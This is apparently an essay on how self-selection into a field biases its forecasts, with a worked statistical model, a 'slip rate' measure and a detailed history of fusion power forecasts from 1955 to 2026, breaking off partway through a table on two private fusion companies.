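# Selection bias in specialist forecasts of fusion, nanotechnology, SETI and space settlement

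## How the choice to enter a field can bias its forecasts

Selection bias skews a field's average forecast when people who already expected success were more likely to enter the field or stay in it. This can happen even when every forecaster is honest and competent. A physicist who thinks fusion power is hopeless will usually work on something else, so a poll of fusion researchers will miss that physicist's opinion.

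Fields organised around a distant goal are the most natural places to suspect this bias. Four of them have records long enough to check: fusion power, the attempt to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei; molecular manufacturing, the branch of nanotechnology that aims to build products by positioning reactive molecules; the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which looks for signals from other civilisations; and space settlement. Specialists, or insiders, meaning the people who work on the technology or search, have predicted dates for success in all four, and many of those dates have passed. The missed dates alone don't show that selection bias is the cause, because at least five other things also make forecasts come out early.

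Philosophy of religion is an unusually clear case of a field that selects for belief. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) cites a 2014 survey in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, against 11.6% of other philosophers. De Cruz's own survey of 139 philosophers of religion suggests that studying the arguments for God mostly doesn't convert people. In that survey, 12.2% had gone from belief to nonbelief and 9.4% the other way, and only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics. The respondents' most common reason for specialising was their religious identity or experience. These are volunteers describing their own pasts, so the figures are rough, but most of the believers seem to have believed before they entered the field. The 72.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether God exists, however able the philosophers are.

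### The model, with numbers

A forecast reflects both what the forecaster has learned on the job and the outlook they had before entering the field, and that outlook affects who enters. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* sets out this model for artificial intelligence, holding that optimists are more likely to become researchers, but the model doesn't depend on anything specific to AI.

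Suppose that a large number of students could each go into some technology, and that each has a guess about how many years away it is. The guesses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 15. Only those who guess under 35 enter, which is about 37% of them. The average guess among the entrants is

40 − 15 × φ(−1/3) / Φ(−1/3) ≈ 40 − 15 × 1.02 ≈ 25 years,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff (35 lies a third of a standard deviation below the mean) and Φ is the share of the curve below it. So the entrants start out about 15 years more hopeful than the whole pool.

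Suppose the entrants then receive entirely sound training, which moves each forecast halfway toward the 40 years that the evidence available at the time supports. They now forecast about 32 years, so a bias of about 8 years remains.

In general form:

bias = (1 − weight on evidence) × (gap at entry).

The weight runs from 0 to 1, and the gap at entry is the evidence-based answer minus the entrants' average guess when they joined. In the example, a weight of 0.9 shrinks the bias to a year and a half, and a weight of 1 eliminates it. Astronomers may well love eclipses, but this doesn't bias their eclipse forecasts, because the evidence settles the answer. Forecasts about a machine that nobody has built are much less constrained by evidence.

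The gap also depends on how much people disagree before they enter. If the same 37% entered but opinions were half as spread out, the gap would halve. The sharp cutoff at 35 is a simplification, since people also choose fields for the salary, the supervisor or the mathematics, and some like a problem because it is far from solved. The gap shrinks as such motives matter more.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed theoretically that even rational people tend to be overoptimistic about the actions they choose if they start from different beliefs. Someone who picks the action that looks most likely to succeed will more often pick one whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers failed to allow for this and were too optimistic about an option even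 before they had committed to it. The error was larger when there were many options, when their values were uncertain and when those values were close together. A graduate student choosing a research topic faces roughly these conditions.

Whether the public is misled depends on whom it hears from. In the example, the 63% who stay out of the field guess about 49 years on average. With the same training as the insiders, they would say 44 or 45, and the average over everybody would be 40 again. As AI Impacts points out, sorting people by optimism introduces no error in itself. The error arises when one group does most of the forecasting. For an obscure technology, that group is usually the insiders, since few other people have learned the subject.

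Following the same people before and after they enter a field is the clearest way to see how much of their optimism they brought with them. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship*, did this for self-employment, using a British panel survey that began in 1991. Each year people said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later, and the next year they reported what had happened. Employees who later became self-employed were about 10% more likely to forecast an improvement than comparable employees who never did. The figure was about 38% for people established in self-employment, and returned to roughly its pre-entry level for those who had left.

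Roughly a quarter of the difference existed before these people started the work, and the rest developed afterward. If the same were true in science, comparing insiders with outsiders at a single point in time would overstate the effect of who chooses to enter a field about fourfold. That is a big assumption, since these people were forecasting their own finances.

People who are optimistic about a field before entering it may have good reasons to be, though this seems not to hold for the self-employed. In *Curb your enthusiasm* (2019), de Meza, Dawson and colleagues found that business owners whose optimism as employees had been above the mean went on to earn about 30% less than those below it, after controlling for their earlier pay. Early enthusiasts for a technology may still have judged its prospects better than the people who stayed away, but only the outcome can show whether they did.

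### Five other reasons for early dates

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own project. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average prediction was only 48.6 days. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes later studies in which groups of business students were more over-optimistic than individuals.

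Comparing insiders with outsiders who have the same information isn't enough to test for selection, because people can give earlier dates for a task simply because they are the ones doing it. In another of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, students with a computer assignment predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days, and took 6.8. Other students, who had read about them and seen their predictions, predicted about 8.5 days, which was too late by about as much as the first group's prediction was too early. Selection doesn't explain the difference, since the first group hadn't joined a field out of enthusiasm for computer assignments. A better test is to ask specialists about a competitor's project. The planning fallacy covers only one's own tasks, whereas someone who entered the field believing that fusion was near should be hopeful about a rival laboratory's reactor too.

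The need to win funds can also bias forecasts. Times Higher Education's *Academics 'regularly lie to get research grants'* (2016) reports on anonymous interviews with 50 senior academics at a British and an Australian university, who spoke of exaggerating the impact of their research to funding agencies. One British professor, quoted in The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, said of such a claim: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." The temptation to exaggerate is much the same with promised dates, though these interviews concerned only promised impact.

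People who enter a field because they are optimistic about it believe their forecasts, so they should give the same dates in a grant proposal and in an anonymous questionnaire, whereas people who shorten their dates to win funding should give later ones when they answer anonymously. *The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, 2006) reports a small version of this comparison with 85 people. Those who told a familiar experimenter how long a task would take underestimated it, as people usually do, but those who answered anonymously did not. The participants had no money at stake, only a wish to look good, so part of what is called the planning fallacy may be an attempt to impress others.

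Early dates also get more publicity than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting a certain technology in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 include it in their books and the others have no reason to mention it, so someone who later collects predictions finds only the early ones. This can happen even if the specialists' opinions are balanced. A survey that asks everyone the same question should capture the late answers too, but if all its respondents were insiders, selection into the field would still bias the results.

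A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition, usually funding, is met. A forecast of "a working plant in twenty years, given this budget" can't be scored as right or wrong if the budget never arrives. NASA Watch's *NASA OIG* (2012) quotes NASA's inspector general on one such case: Congress gave the Commercial Crew Program, which was to buy astronauts' rides to the space station from private companies, less than half of what the president had requested for 2012, and NASA's earliest expected date for the service moved to 2017. The previous date would look optimistic to a reader who didn't know what budget it assumed.

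If a shortage of money explains the delays, projects that got their money should have finished near their forecast dates. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (2012) includes a counterexample, the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover. Its development cost rose from $969 million to $1.77 billion, and it still launched two years late. Officials told the auditors that senior managers had accepted the project's own optimistic estimates and given less credence to independent assessments, which had suggested that it would need more money and time. A forecast that is conditional on funding can therefore hide an optimistic estimate of cost, so when forecasters blame a missed date on a lack of money, it is worth checking whether the sum they asked for would have been enough. The auditors also describe what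 people at NASA call "Hubble Psychology", after the space telescope, which is the expectation that a late project will get extra money and that its eventual success will make everyone forget the overrun. This expectation gives managers little reason to name a later date at the start.

Finally, the science may turn out to be harder than anyone had reason to expect. In the worked example, the evidence pointed to 40 years and the specialists said 32. If the technology takes 80, they missed by 48 years, and selection accounts for 8 of them. A sceptic with the same evidence and no stake in the outcome would have missed by 40. This comparison matters most for old forecasts, because a large error makes the effect of selection look large whether or not it was. If surprise is the cause, informed outsiders at the time should have been nearly as wrong as the specialists, and forecasts should jump when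 a particular obstacle is discovered. Technologies should also sometimes arrive sooner than the specialists expected.

### The slip rate

Many of these forecasts concern things that still haven't happened, so the final error is unknown. What one can measure is how fast the forecast date recedes. The slip rate, which is not a standard statistic, is the number of years by which the forecast date moves later, divided by the calendar years that passed between the two forecasts. An invented example:

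- In 1980, specialists expect the first plant in 2010.
- In 2000, specialists expect it in 2025.

The date moved 15 years in 20, a slip rate of 0.75. A rate of 0 means the technology is on schedule, and a rate of 1 means it is always the same number of years away. The rate can also exceed 1. In 2009 NASA expected to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2014, and by 2012, according to its Office of Inspector General, it expected to launch in 2018. The date slipped four years in three, a rate of about 1.3. To give a meaningful rate, the two forecasts have to concern the same milestone and should preferably come from the same sort of people.

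The slip rate limits how much selection can explain, though it doesn't identify a cause. If specialists forecast 32 years when the true figure is 40, and everyone's guesses shrink in proportion to the time remaining, the specialists will forecast 24 years a decade later, when 30 remain. Their predicted date will have moved by two years in ten, a slip rate of 0.2. The rate is higher if public opinion never updates and each new generation enters the field with the same 25-year guess. Newcomers who then move halfway to the evidence will forecast about 27 years when 30 remain, which gives a slip rate of 0.5. In this model, if the true date stays fixed, the slip rate reaches 1 only when specialists give the evidence no weight. If a field's goal has stayed thirty years away for decades, selection is probably not the only cause. Funding may have fallen short, or a problem may have turned out harder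 than it looked.

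## Fusion power: seventy years of forecasts from public programmes

Physicists have joked for decades that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. That would be a slip rate of 1, meaning that the forecast date moves back a year for every year that passes, and the record of the public programmes is close to it. The programmes also left good records of their budgets and technical problems, so some of the rival explanations for the delay can be checked.

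### What a reactor must achieve

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires extremely hot fuel. The fuel that fuses most easily, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, needs about 100 million degrees Celsius, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Starpower* (1987), a study for the US Congress. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have broken up into nuclei and electrons.

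To release more energy than it took to heat, the plasma has to be dense enough and hold its heat for long enough, as well as being hot enough. Engineers can trade density against confinement time, because only their product matters. For deuterium and tritium, the product has to reach roughly 10¹⁴ seconds per cubic centimetre, for example 10¹⁴ nuclei per cubic centimetre with a confinement time of one second. According to the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from ERDA, the agency then in charge of US energy research, every other fuel needs a product at least ten times higher.

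No solid container can withstand such a plasma, so most public programmes have tried to hold it with magnetic fields. Charged particles spiral around magnetic field lines, and early designers hoped they would drift across the field only when they collided, which would have made the leak slow. But a plasma carries electric currents that produce their own magnetic fields. A small bulge can distort the field so that the bulge grows until the plasma hits the wall, and finer turbulence carries heat outward even when the plasma as a whole stays in place. In *Fusion Research with a Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), the fusion specialists Robert Hirsch, Gerald Kulcinski and Ramy Shanny recall that during the first decade researchers discovered new instabilities "at an alarming rate". Straight devices also leaked from their open ends. ERDA noted that a reactor of one such type would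 have to be many kilometres long unless someone found a way to plug its ends.

The breakthrough was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that one of theirs had reached a product of 10¹², about a hundredth of what a reactor needs, at temperatures of several million degrees. Many Americans doubted the data until a British team took its own instruments to Moscow in 1969 and found the machine worked even better than the Soviets had said. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999) put tokamaks within a factor of about 20 of reactor conditions for temperature, density and confinement time combined. Most rival magnetic designs were short by a factor of 100,000 or more.

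### Forecasts from 1955 to 1976

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, made the first famous forecast in 1955 as president of a United Nations conference in Geneva. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, quotes him as predicting that someone would find a controlled way to release fusion energy "within the next two decades". Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists thought this highly optimistic, and that Bhabha replied that he was being conservative.

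Bhabha was a prominent outsider to fusion research, so selection into the field can't explain his error. Someone who had built a career on atomic energy may still have been hopeful about every form of it. His date was much the same as that of the American fusion researchers, who worked in secret until 1958 and, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, took care to say that practical uses were at least 10 to 20 years away. At the time, nobody knew much about how plasmas behave.

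Temming, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, reprints a February 1968 forecast by David Rose, a pioneer of fusion reactor engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rose thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. If development had begun at the end of those five years, fusion would have reached the grid between 1993 and 2003. The middle of that range, 1998, is 23 years later than Bhabha's date of 1975. Rose made his forecast 13 years after Bhabha, so the expected date slipped by about 1.8 years per year. This rate is rough because it compares two individuals, only one of them a specialist.

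ERDA's 1976 plan is a much more careful forecast. Its planners refused to give a single date because others would decide the budget. Instead, they described five levels of funding, which they called "logics".

| Funding level | First demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | not given |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
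| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to level IV, faster programmes were also cheaper, because they would pay laboratories and staff for fewer years. Level III, the reference case, gave a date of 1998, which is also the middle of Rose's range, so the forecast hadn't slipped in eight years. These were good years for the field, as the tokamak had proved successful and the US fusion budget grew more than tenfold between 1972 and 1979.

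Even level II required the budget to rise from $303 million in 1978 to $572 million in 1988, in constant dollars. Instead, the budget fell in real terms after 1977, and by 1987 it was about half its peak. A 1980 law recommended doubling it within seven years, but Congress never appropriated the money. By 1997, according to Hirsch, Kulcinski and Shanny, it was about a quarter of the peak. The programme therefore received less than level II funding, and the planners had warned that below that level a practical system might never be built. Strictly speaking, the missed dates of 1990 to 2005 don't refute the plan, because they were conditional on funding that the programme didn't receive.

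People inside the field remember the forecast date receding more steadily. *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) looks back on 60 years of briefings in which the promised wait for a reactor always matched the age of the research, at first one decade, then two, then three. A date that follows this pattern recedes by two years every year, a slip rate of 2. Selection alone can't produce that, because in the model of the previous section, hopeful newcomers could raise the slip rate to at most 1 if the true date stayed fixed. A higher rate over a long period means that the true date was itself receding, or that the specialists kept getting bad news about it.

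### Forecasts since 1985

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke on 45 documents published between 1985 and 2022. They searched for phrases such as "years away" and recorded the number in each document, taking the middle of any range. They separated the numbers for the first plant to supply a grid (the demonstration plant) from those for the first commercial plant, and fitted a straight line and a curve to each group. The second column below shows their headline figures, which come from the curve for the demonstration plant. The other two columns are calculated from those figures.

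| Year of forecast | Years away | Target date | Slip rate over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

(The curve peaks in 2006, which is only possible if these values belong to 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. Each target date would then be a year earlier, with the same slip rates.)

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", because the wait has shortened by ten years since 2013. Over the whole thirty years, though, it shortened by only a year and a half. The target date moved about 28.5 years later, a slip rate of 0.95, which is close to the rate of 1 that the joke implies. The target date did not move in the last decade.

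These figures are less reliable than they look. By a count of the quotations, 13 of the 45 documents only repeat a version of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. One of them, a 2011 book, mentions the idea that fusion is "always 50 years away" in order to dispel it, but is recorded as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues argue that authors choose which number to cite, so the number reflects their own expectations. This argument seems weak, because people repeat a joke as they heard it. Of the 13 documents, 11 are in the commercial group, so the demonstration figures are less affected.

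Only one of the demonstration group's 23 numbers dates from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", which sounds more like the memory of an old promise than a forecast. The figure of 19.3 years for 1993 depends heavily on this remark, as do the slip rates of 1.9 for the following decade and 0.95 for the whole period.

The commercial group, too, has few forecasts for some years. The only two between 1993 and 2002 are both by Kulcinski, who was arguing at the time that the tokamak was a dead end. Yet Takeda and colleagues take the peak in the group's curve, at 53 years in 2001, as a sign of pessimism among scientists.

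The straight lines depend less on a few early points, but neither is statistically significant. The slope is −0.25 years per year for the demonstration plant (p = 0.21) and −0.43 for the commercial one (p = 0.17). One sentence of the article swaps these slopes, but the next gives them correctly. A slope of −0.25 means that the wait shortens by a quarter of a year annually, a slip rate of 0.75. The data are also compatible with a slope of zero, so the straight-line fit can't rule out the joke that the wait never shortens. The curves are significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004), so expectations probably rose and fell, but this doesn't make up for the missing early data.

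Comparing official plans directly avoids the need to fit a curve. In the 1976 reference case, an American demonstration plant would be running in 1998. A 2021 National Academies report, which Takeda and colleagues include, set out a path to an American pilot plant running by 2040. The date slipped 42 years in 45 years, a rate of 0.93. Both forecasts are conditional and they assume different budgets, but they come from the same country and the same kind of planner, and the result is close to the fitted curve's.

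It is harder to confirm that the average forecast date held still over the last decade. Europe's official date went from 2050 in a 2012 roadmap to "the 2050s" in 2019, which is too vague to give a slip rate. Takeda and colleagues also attribute much of the recent optimism to private companies, which the earlier documents hardly mention. The average date may therefore have held still partly because more optimistic people began making forecasts.

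### Whether money explains the delay

Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, gives the usual defence of the field in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, arguing that fusion stayed thirty years away because governments funded it at a "sub-critical level" for much of the time.

Considerable evidence supports this argument. The 1976 reference case would have cost $15.5 billion from 1978 on, or about $37 billion in 1996 dollars. According to Hirsch, Kulcinski and Shanny, the United States had spent a little over $12 billion in 1996 dollars on the main line of fusion research from its start to 1997. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the budget fell because the energy crisis had become less urgent, not because of poor results. The forecast date also stayed the same between 1968 and 1976, when support was growing.

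The defence also holds only if the planners asked for enough money, and the evidence suggests they did not. In 1976 ERDA allowed $1.2 billion for building the demonstration plant, about $4.4 billion in 2015 dollars. The nearest thing anyone has since tried to build is ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, which should produce 500 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Hirsch's *Fusion Research* (2015), in Issues in Science and Technology, put its cost at over $50 billion, about five times the early estimates. Hirsch is a critic of the project, and the true figure is hard to establish because the seven partners supply their own parts and need not publish what they pay. But even the 1997 estimate of $10 billion was more than three times ERDA's allowance, after adjusting for inflation.

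Forecasts can also be checked against the machines that governments did fund. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was the first large step in the 1976 plan and was meant to reach breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the heating puts in. In 1987, with the reactor already running, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that existing experiments would probably reach breakeven by 1990. The Princeton machine closed in 1997 with a best result of about a quarter of breakeven. Its larger European counterpart, the Joint European Torus, reached about two-thirds and closed in 2023. Tight budgets delayed some of this work, but they don't explain why finished machines fell so far short of a forecast made three years ahead.

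The engineering has turned out to be difficult too. Most of the energy from fusing deuterium and tritium comes out as fast neutrons, which make the reactor's structure brittle and radioactive. Tokamak plasmas can also collapse suddenly. Hirsch cites a 2011 conference paper according to which such a collapse in ITER could expose parts of the wall to ten times the heat needed to melt them. Laboratory work at the University of Wisconsin suggests that helium from the reaction will blister even tungsten, the usual choice for the hottest surfaces. The 1976 planners knew they had to solve the materials problem, which was one of 21 items on their list, but they couldn't know how long it would take.

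Pleasant surprises included new ways of running tokamaks, discovered during the 1990s, which Stacey reports halved the projected cost of their electricity. On balance, though, a fully funded demonstration plant would probably have been finished well after 1998, at several times the planned price. The lack of money explains why nobody built one, but it doesn't show that the planners' dates were sound.

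The best evidence on whether selection made those dates too early is an outside review from 1978. The first head of the Department of Energy's research office thought the fusion budget was too large for such uncertain prospects, and commissioned a high-level panel, expecting it to recommend cuts. The panel instead praised the programme and recommended none. It was more cautious than the insiders in wanting no successor to the Princeton machine until someone had made a convincing case that tokamaks could become attractive power plants. Informed outsiders therefore shared much of the field's confidence, which suggests that selection was not the main source of the error.

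### Insiders who became critics

Selection can also occur when specialists leave the field. If nine specialists expect fusion in 20 years and a tenth expects it in 60, the average forecast is 24 years. If the tenth leaves, the average falls to 20, although nobody has changed their mind.

Lawrence Lidsky is the clearest case in fusion. He was a student of Rose's ideas, the founding editor of the *Journal of Fusion Energy* and a deputy to the head of MIT's fusion centre. In 1983 he published "The Trouble With Fusion" because, as MIT News' *Retired MIT Professor Lidsky dies; questioned fusion power research* quotes him, "I couldn't get an internal discussion going." He resigned from the centre soon afterwards, and Congress cut fusion funding by 5% the next year.

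Lidsky objected mainly to the choice of deuterium and tritium as fuel, rather than to the forecast dates. He accepted that physicists might well get them to burn, but argued that the neutrons would force any such reactor to be large, complicated, expensive and unreliable, so no utility would want it. He preferred fuels that release few neutrons or none. Stacey, a fusion engineer at Georgia Tech, replied that advanced materials would reduce the neutron damage and that Lidsky's alternative fuels would need much better confinement. He also thought the plasma and the parts around it could have a total radius of 3 to 4 metres, rather than the 5 Lidsky had estimated. But he conceded part of Lidsky's point by projecting that fusion electricity would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission reactors.

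Hirsch ran the federal fusion programme from 1972 to 1976, pushed it towards the Princeton machine and started the planning that led to the 1976 document. He left for a promotion within the same agency, so the programme didn't lose a doubter when he left. He expressed doubts in later articles, after working in the oil industry and with the electric utilities. In 1997 he and his co-authors called for an end to the focus on tokamaks, and in 2015 he wrote that tokamak power would "almost certainly be a commercial failure". He may have changed his mind because he learned more, because he no longer had a programme to defend, or both. He didn't stop believing in fusion, and in the 1997 article he and his co-authors declared "faith that one or more concepts will ultimately prove viable."

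Two well-known critics can't have shifted the average opinion of a field with hundreds of members. Lidsky's story matters more because it suggests that expressing doubt had consequences, which his colleagues could see. Stacey, an insider who defends the programme, reports that most people working in magnetic fusion in 1999 saw substantial achievement and good prospects, while the views of decision-makers and some influential outsiders were at "considerable variance" with this and closer to those of the critics. This is one engineer's impression, not a survey. Selection would produce the gap he describes, but the same gap would appear if the insiders simply knew more.

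### ITER and the public demonstration plants

ITER is the best current test of the funding defence, because its partners committed to building it. They formally launched the project in 2007 and planned to complete it in about 2017. By 2015, according to Hirsch, the date was 2027, and in 2018 Temming gave it as 2025. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new schedule, with research to begin in 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium in 2039. The starting date therefore moved back about 17 years between 2007 and 2024, a slip rate of 1. That somewhat overstates the delay, since the machine will be more complete when it starts under the new schedule. The managers blamed the pandemic and defects in large components, neither of which is a shortage of money.

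The public demonstration plants come later still. The documents that Takeda and colleagues collected give 2040 for both STEP, the British government's plant, and the American pilot plant. In 2019 European planners gave the 2050s for theirs, and in 2022 Japanese researchers said that a generator should be feasible no later than the 2050s. Private companies promise earlier dates. Europe's plant depends most directly on ITER, because its designers want to learn from ITER's experiments first. When they settled on the 2050s, they expected ITER to burn deuterium and tritium from 2035, so ITER's new schedule takes four years from any margin they had.

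## Fusion power: laser ignition and the private companies

Physicists at the National Ignition Facility, a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, expected to achieve ignition by 2012 but did so in 2022. In laser fusion, ignition means a shot that releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target. A shortage of money partly explains the tokamaks' delays but not this one, because the government kept funding the machine even though it cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the first estimate.

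### The forecast of ignition by 2012

The laser makes the fuel so dense that it needs to hold together for only about a ten-billionth of a second, whereas a tokamak confines a thin plasma for seconds. The facility's 192 beams enter a small gold cylinder, called a hohlraum, through holes in its ends and heat the inner wall until the wall fills the cylinder with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule about two millimetres wide, lined with frozen deuterium and tritium, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward at hundreds of kilometres per second. As the capsule collapses, fusion begins in a central hot spot about as wide as a human hair. The burn spreads if the helium nuclei from these reactions heat the surrounding fuel faster than the heat escapes.

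Workers finished the laser in March 2009, and the programme planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. The planners relied on computer simulations of the implosion, in which the chosen design released roughly ten times as much energy as the laser supplied, which seemed to leave a wide margin for error. But physicists had checked the simulations against older lasers with only a few per cent of the new one's energy, so they had to extrapolate to the higher energy.

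By the deadline, the best shots had released a few kilojoules, well under 1% of the laser's energy. The X-rays pushed harder on some parts of the capsule than on others, so it didn't collapse evenly. Small flaws also grew during the implosion and mixed cold capsule material into the fuel. Some of these flaws came from the thin membrane that held the capsule in place and the tube used to fill it, which the simulations had largely left out.

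Outside reviewers had been more cautious. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the plans in 2005, when the first attempts were due in 2010. It was broadly positive about the programme but thought early success was possible but unlikely. In July 2012, reviewers for the Department of Energy called the chance of ignition before the end of that year extremely low. A government review in 2016 questioned whether the laser could achieve ignition in its existing form.

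The outsiders therefore judged the date better than Livermore did, but were worse at judging whether ignition was possible. After 2012 Livermore's physicists changed the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, and later changed the capsule. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a shot in August 2021 released more than 1.3 megajoules, about 25 times the facility's 2018 record. Attempts to repeat it over the following months reached about half that at best. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) describes the best result since, on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13.

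Measured from the completion of the laser, the forecast wait was 3.5 years and the actual wait was 13.7:

13.7 / 3.5 ≈ 3.9.

A closer forecast came from an outsider, Danny Hillis, a computer designer and co-founder of the Long Now Foundation. In 2010 he bet that by the end of 2020 an experiment would produce more usable fusion energy than it took to ignite the fuel, most likely with a laser. If the 2022 shot counts as success, the wait was 12 years instead of 10, a ratio of 1.2. This is one person's bet, and he predicted only that ignition would happen by a certain date, which is easier than predicting when.

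Selection bias could have contributed to Livermore's error, but not all other laser fusion specialists shared the laboratory's confidence. Stephen Bodner, who ran a rival laser programme at the US Naval Research Laboratory until 1999, argued for years that the Livermore machine would fail to ignite its targets. His programme competed with Livermore's for money, which gave him a reason to criticise the machine. Still, the disagreement fits the planning fallacy or the pressure to justify an expensive project better than optimism across the profession.

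### From ignition to a power plant

In a 2010 talk at the Long Now Foundation, Ed Moses, then the facility's director, said a laser fusion engine could produce "clean fusion power this decade." Sixteen years later, no laser fusion machine has sent electricity to a grid, so the wait is already at least 1.6 times as long as he suggested.

The definition of ignition counts only the laser light that reaches the target. To produce that light, the laser uses roughly 300 megajoules of electricity. If a power station had turned 40% of the energy from the record shot into electricity, it would have recovered about 3.4 megajoules, or about 1% of what the laser used. To run its own laser, a plant needs

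laser efficiency × gain × efficiency of turning heat into electricity > 1.

A newer kind of laser might turn 10% of its electricity into light. If the plant converted 40% of the fusion energy into electricity, the gain would have to exceed 25 before the plant had any electricity to sell.

The plant would also have to fire much more often. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, interviewed in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, puts the current rate at one to three shots a day and the rate a plant needs at about ten a second, or about 864,000 a day. Firing at the current rate already damages the optics. Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that increased damage had led to a temporary limit on the laser's energy.

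Each of those shots would destroy a target. The record shot released enough heat to make about one kilowatt-hour of electricity, worth perhaps ten cents, while the facility's precisely made targets cost thousands of dollars each. Power plant designers assume much larger yields, but even a 100-megajoule shot would make only about a dollar's worth of electricity.

Livermore built the laser to study nuclear weapons, so it never tried to make the machine efficient. Tammy Ma, who directs the laboratory's fusion energy institute, told Gizmodo in 2026 that fusion energy is worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five". That is much looser than the timetable Moses gave before the laboratory achieved ignition, though Ma didn't intend it as a forecast.

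### What the companies expect

Dozens of private companies now promise fusion electricity sooner than the public programmes do. Their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, has surveyed them every year since 2021. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compares the 2021 and 2026 surveys. In the first, over two-thirds of companies expected fusion electricity to enter the grid in the 2030s, and a further 20% expected it later. In the second, 71% expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s.

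The 2025 survey was more hopeful than either. According to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*, 84% of the companies that answered expected grid electricity before the end of the 2030s, and 53% by 2035. The fall to 71% a year later may partly reflect a change in how the answers were counted. With about 50 companies answering, it amounts to only six or seven companies. The industry's expected decade hasn't moved over the five years, so the slip rate is about 0.

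That is better than the public programmes managed, but it is a weak test. "The 2030s" is a wide range, and few companies have had to abandon it yet. The group also grew from 23 companies in 2021 to 56 in 2026. New companies tend to start with optimistic dates, while those that fail stop answering surveys, so the average date can stay the same even if individual companies fall behind.

In the Fusion Industry Association's survey *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 31 of 41 companies expected to deliver power to the grid themselves by 2035, but only 24 of 45 expected anyone to have done so by then. These answers are inconsistent, because a company that expects to deliver power by 2035 must also expect that someone will. Slightly different sets of companies answered the two questions, but this removes the inconsistency only if almost every company that skipped the second question was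 one of the 31.

The planning fallacy or the need to attract investors could explain the companies' extra optimism about their own reactors. Selection doesn't explain it, though it may still affect their forecasts for the industry as a whole.

The companies' dates also depend on funding. In 2025 the median company estimated that it needed about $700 million more to deliver a commercial plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded company, has raised about $4 billion, and Fusion Energy Base reports that its latest $1 billion, all meant for its first power plant, won't cover the plant's full cost. This suggests that the median estimate is too low. Some rival designs are smaller and may be cheaper, but the American planners of 1976 also asked for too little.

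### Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion

Two companies have given dates that are early and specific enough to check.

| Company and milestone | Earlier date | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth: large superconducting magnet | 2021 | worked in 2021 |
| Commonwealth: SPARC, an experimental tokamak, built | 2025 | about 80% built, due in early to mid 2027 |
| Commonwealth: first power plant | by 2033 | early 2030s |
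| Helion: net electricity from Polaris, a prototype | 2024 | company has dropped the term "net electricity" |
| Helion: electricity for Microsoft from Orion, a power plant | 2028 | "initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

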